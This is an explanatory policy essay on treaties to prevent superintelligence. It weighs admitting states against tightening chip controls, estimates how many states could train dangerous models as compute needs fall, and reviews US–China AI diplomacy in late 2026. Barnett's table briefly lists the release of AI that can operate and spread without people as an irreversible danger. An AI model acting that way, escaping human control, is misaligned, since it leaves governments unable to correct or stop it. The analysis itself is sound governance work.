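Each new member could gain a veto over changes to the agreement. Suppose every member of a governing council must approve a necessary cut in the limits, and each independently has a 95% chance of doing so. A council of two would approve the cut 90% of the time, a council of ten 60%, and a council of 30 only 21%. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids much of this problem by admitting states without giving them a vote. They argue that the agreement can adapt fastest if few parties have to consent to changes.

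A new member might also cheat. It can learn what inspectors look for, and it can hide illegal work behind permitted work, as Iraq did at a nuclear site that the IAEA was inspecting. Members will also expect a share of the benefits, such as chips for hospitals or universities, and a few thousand of those chips would be enough to train a strong model.

Tighter controls don't need the target's consent and can begin quickly. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The think tank IFP had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting abroad and another 7% through smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

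If enforcement closed both routes and China replaced none of the loss, it would have about 60% of the chips it would otherwise have had. Using the formula for the time to reach a capability, a one-off loss of that size adds between five and six months if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, and under three months if it falls 10-fold. Removing 90% of the chips would add about two years at the 3-fold rate and one year at the 10-fold rate. Partial denial therefore gains little time against a state that already has many chips.

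The target can also retaliate. China has suspended its curbs on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment, but it could reimpose them. A small state with no such leverage would be easier to pressure.

### Why broad treaties tend to be shallow

No world government enforces treaties, so a treaty lasts only if its members do better by staying than by leaving. The economist Scott Barrett calls such a treaty *self-enforcing*. In a 1994 paper on environmental agreements, he showed that a self-enforcing treaty can attract many states only when they would gain little more by cooperating than by acting alone.

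In a simplified version of the argument, 100 identical states each decide whether to limit their pollution. Restraint costs a state 10 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. A state acting alone would lose 7, so none does. If four states act together, each gets 12 for a cost of 10 and is better off by 2. If one of them left, the other three would each get only 9 for a cost of 10 and would give up, so the one that left would lose its gain of 2. But a fifth state has no reason to join, because the four will continue without it and joining would leave it 7 worse off. The treaty stays at four members, although each of the 100 states would gain 290 if all took part.

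If the benefit is only 0.6, it takes 17 members to make restraint worthwhile, since 17 × 0.6 is 10.2. The treaty is broader, but each member gains just 0.2, much less than before.

Barrett responds to this pessimistic result by arguing that members can change the incentives through trade. Suppose the benefit is again 3, and each member refuses some trade with non-members, so that a non-member loses 0.5 for every state in the treaty. A state saves 7 by staying outside, but once 15 states have joined, it also loses 7.5, so every remaining state does better by joining. A *minimum participation clause*, under which a treaty takes effect only when enough states have ratified it, protects the first 14 from bearing the costs alone.

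The Montreal Protocol on ozone took effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controls, had ratified it. It also restricts members' trade in those chemicals with non-members. Barrett regards these trade restrictions as an important reason that nearly every state has joined.

A coalition that controls the chip supply could apply the same pressure with far fewer members. TSMC is in Taiwan, ASML is in the Netherlands, and the leading chip designers are American, so a handful of governments could impose most of the penalty for staying outside. The threat to withhold chips has to be credible, though, and carrying it out hurts the sellers. American officials disagree about whether to sell. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish.

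Preventing superintelligence also differs from reducing pollution because one uncontrolled superintelligence could undo everyone else's restraint, whereas one state's emissions do only a little harm. Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* describes similar problems, such as eradicating smallpox, in which success depends on the country that does least. A state that accepts the danger has no reason to free-ride, because it could lose everything the treaty protects by staying outside. It only needs to be confident that the others will comply.

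That reassurance depends on every capable state seeing the danger the same way. A government that doubts superintelligence is near, or believes it could control one, is still tempted to leave the restraint to others. If the treaty took effect only when all capable states had joined, one such government could block it.

A participation clause that names the states capable when it is signed would also go out of date as compute needs fall. Negotiators could instead define the necessary participants as states with more than a set amount of computing power on their territory, and lower that amount along with the other limits. Everyone would then at least know in advance which governments the coalition would need to approach next.

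### What proposals offer to outsiders

Scher and colleagues would open membership to every country. They expect the United States and China to attract nearly all other states, helped by benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that refuse to join would face export controls on chips and chipmaking supplies, sanctions and visa bans, with force as a last resort.

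The expectation is plausible while the two governments agree, since they host most of the world's AI chips and strongly influence other countries' trade. But a state might refuse because it would have no vote. India never joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty lets five states keep their weapons.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely more on deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state trying to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first perhaps with cyberattacks and ultimately with strikes on data centres. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. For terrorists and other rogue actors, they recommend nonproliferation, with governments tracking chips much as they track nuclear material and developers protecting model weights from theft.

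An advantage of deterrence is that it doesn't require a rival to join an agreement. It works best against large projects, which are easier for an attacker to find. Once 325 chips are enough to reach dangerous capability, the site could be in an office building. Attacks can also end inspections, as they did in Iran, and without inspections the next small site is harder to find.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes trading access for compliance. Members, led by the United States and its allies, would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep non-members from undercutting these commitments, partly by controlling chip exports. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. That programme's history also shows a risk of sharing, since peaceful nuclear assistance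 can help a weapons programme, as Canada's reactor did in India.

Cloud access would reduce this risk because the chips would stay in data centres the coalition controls. But the recipient would have to trust the supplier not to cut it off, so some governments would insist on owning chips.

The proposals differ most on China. Scher and colleagues would need China to join, O'Keefe would start without it, and Hendrycks and his co-authors would deter it as a rival. Whether China joins also affects smaller states outside the agreement, which could turn to Huawei for chips only if China stayed out.

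### From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose Capability X takes 10²⁶ FLOP when the agreement begins, and the compute needed then falls a hundredfold. At the rates used earlier, that fall would take roughly two to four years. The table keeps the earlier assumptions about chip speed and price and assumes a 90-day training run. It counts every state with enough chips on its territory, whoever owns them, and ignores shortages of engineers.

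| Compute needed for Capability X | H100s for a 90-day run | Cost at the H100's launch price | Rough number of capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | $1.1 billion | About 10 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | $110 million | 20 to 25 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 | $11 million | More than 30 |

The counts are guesses based on incomplete data. The United States and China easily meet the first requirement. There is no complete public breakdown of the 3.6 million H100-equivalents in other countries. An equal split among 30 countries would give each 120,000, but the real distribution is much less even, so perhaps eight have at least 32,500.

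Public supercomputers give a firmer minimum for the next stage. Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100, Switzerland's Alps more than 10,000, Japan's ABCI 3.0 about 6,100, Britain's Isambard-AI about 5,400 and Spain's MareNostrum 5 about 4,500. Italy's Leonardo has nearly 14,000 A100s, equivalent to about 4,300 H100s. Each could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Adding the United States and China makes eight states, without counting commercial data centres elsewhere.

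For the last stage, researchers at the University of Oxford counted 32 countries with specialised AI data centres in 2025. Most of them probably have at least 325 H100-equivalents, and other governments could afford to buy that many.

At 10²⁶ FLOP, adding members and tightening controls are both workable. Most of the capable states besides China are probably American allies or partners, so the coalition would have to persuade only a few governments. Tighter controls can also work against a state without a large stock of chips, since it would need to buy tens of thousands of them and build a large site.

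If dangerous capability takes only 10²⁵ FLOP of training, export controls on chips begin to fail. One smuggling broker ordered 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company, which would have been enough to complete a training run of that size in about four months. Export controls also don't affect supercomputers that other states already own. The coalition would need those states' governments to accept inspection, and 20 to 25 governments are still few enough to negotiate with.

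If training a dangerous model takes only 10²⁴ FLOP, denying chips to outside states is almost useless unless they have hardly any. Adding members would mean including nearly every country with a modern data centre, since one refusal would leave the danger in place. Each government would also have to police the companies and universities that could train the model. Treaties can take decades to reach that breadth. France and China, both nuclear-armed, joined the non-proliferation treaty only in 1992, 22 years after it took effect.

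Admitting most states is therefore better than tightening controls on them, and the coalition should offer membership well before they can build dangerous AI. A promise of chips is most persuasive while a state has few, but it keeps some value later because states also want chips to run AI services. The coalition should reserve tighter controls and pressure for governments that refuse to join, and use the time this gains to change their minds or prepare defences.

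### Which losses governments can reverse

Acting early is difficult if nobody knows how far compute needs have fallen towards the danger point. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Barnett's judgement | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |
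| Difficult to reverse | Loss of track of existing chips; loss of track of new chips; training across many sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithmic progress; new and far more efficient kinds of AI; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can operate and spread without people |

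Political developments are usually easier for governments to reverse than technical ones. A state that refuses inspectors this year can admit them after a change of government, but it cannot make a widely known training method secret again.

This seems to favour controlling technology first and seeking members later. But Barnett also describes how a state's refusal of verification can directly cause research restrictions to fail and dangerous models to appear. If a state stayed outside for three years and trained such a model, joining later would not reverse the damage. The coalition would then have to monitor even the few chips needed to run the model.

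Failing to tighten controls early can also make it harder to add members. Untracked chips make governments less willing to accept verification, because they cannot be sure that their rivals have declared everything. The ratings are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning behind this link is sound.

Barnett finds no clear warning of a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, and researchers can't reliably test whether a system could set off catastrophic AI development by itself. Governments might recognise the threshold only after crossing it, so Barnett recommends acting before there is clear evidence that it is close.

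Most of the proposed early steps are preparations that would not stop AI development. Governments would locate chip stockpiles and crack down on smuggling. New chips would have to confirm their location to work, through a mechanism the owner could not switch off. Sellers would restrict direct purchases by small buyers, who could use chips through the cloud instead, so that most hardware stayed in a few large data centres.

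Barnett also wants to keep chipmaking concentrated. At a minimum, governments would export chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept future verification. That would make the export control an early form of membership policy.

Governments would also need to know what their own developers are building. Companies would report capabilities, incidents and hardware, and inspectors might work permanently at their sites, as they do at American nuclear plants. Public laboratories could develop ways to check whether chips are training a model or only running one. Existing methods are at an early stage and would have to withstand a state trying to defeat them.

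Barnett thinks these measures would cost relatively little now. That is probably true of reporting and research, but less so of the restrictions on buyers. Companies and governments that want their own chips might turn to suppliers that don't require location checks, and more would do so as Huawei's output grew.

Barnett expects an agreement to grow from a US–China core, with each country bringing in its allies. Expanding it this way would be harder if more countries led in AI or fewer aligned with either power. A war between the United States and China would make even basic talks infeasible. But distrust alone need not prevent inspection, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks of each other's nuclear sites under the START treaties.

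### Where diplomacy stands at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, governments had not agreed to limit AI training. At a September summit in Washington, the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits. They also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

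CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump ruled out slowing down at the same time, telling reporters that the United States led China by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes". Most measured lags are shorter, at four to eight months. A government that overestimates its lead will think it can wait longer to negotiate than it really can.

The United States has been building a group of partners around the chip supply. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica to make AI supply chains more secure. The EU joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Bean writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the initiative by then had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and that critics call it non-binding and unfocused.

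On 15 November, the US State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration under this initiative. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the partners as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Some accounts count nine governments in total. NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains*, which relays a Financial Times report, leaves out Singapore.

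The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, including both knowledge and goods. They will draw up a joint list of technologies to protect, according to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*. They accept no limit on their own AI development. The declaration is therefore a step towards tighter controls on outsiders, and its working groups could later help a coalition track chips.

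Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that an American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. Dutch participation would matter most because ASML is a Dutch company.

The pattern of signatures resembles Barrett's trade-off between breadth and depth. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries joined a general statement on AI opportunity in June, whereas the more specific November declaration began with ten. The difference is only suggestive, because more governments may still sign the November declaration.

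China's foreign ministry responded that it opposes closed and exclusive groups in AI. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which President Xi Jinping promoted to Asia-Pacific leaders in 2025 as a way to set rules and share benefits among all countries, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States has rejected regulating AI through international bodies, so each of the two largest AI powers is offering other countries a forum that its rival opposes.

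Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and said that AI must remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he did not say what they would cover or when they would apply.

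Bessent added that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Such a commitment would also not restrict training, so even full compliance would not change how soon an outsider reaches Capability X.

The incident channel agreed in September was not yet operating in mid-November, and senior officials still relied mainly on direct contact. Military talks are further along. Defence officials from the two countries met twice in November to discuss crisis communication and unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders covered reducing nuclear risks, but AI was not among its reported topics.

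Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Florida. Barnett suggests that the two governments could build trust by telling each other where their large AI data centres are, but neither had publicly agreed to this. American chip controls are making that exchange harder. After the November restrictions on remote access, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of violating the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures.
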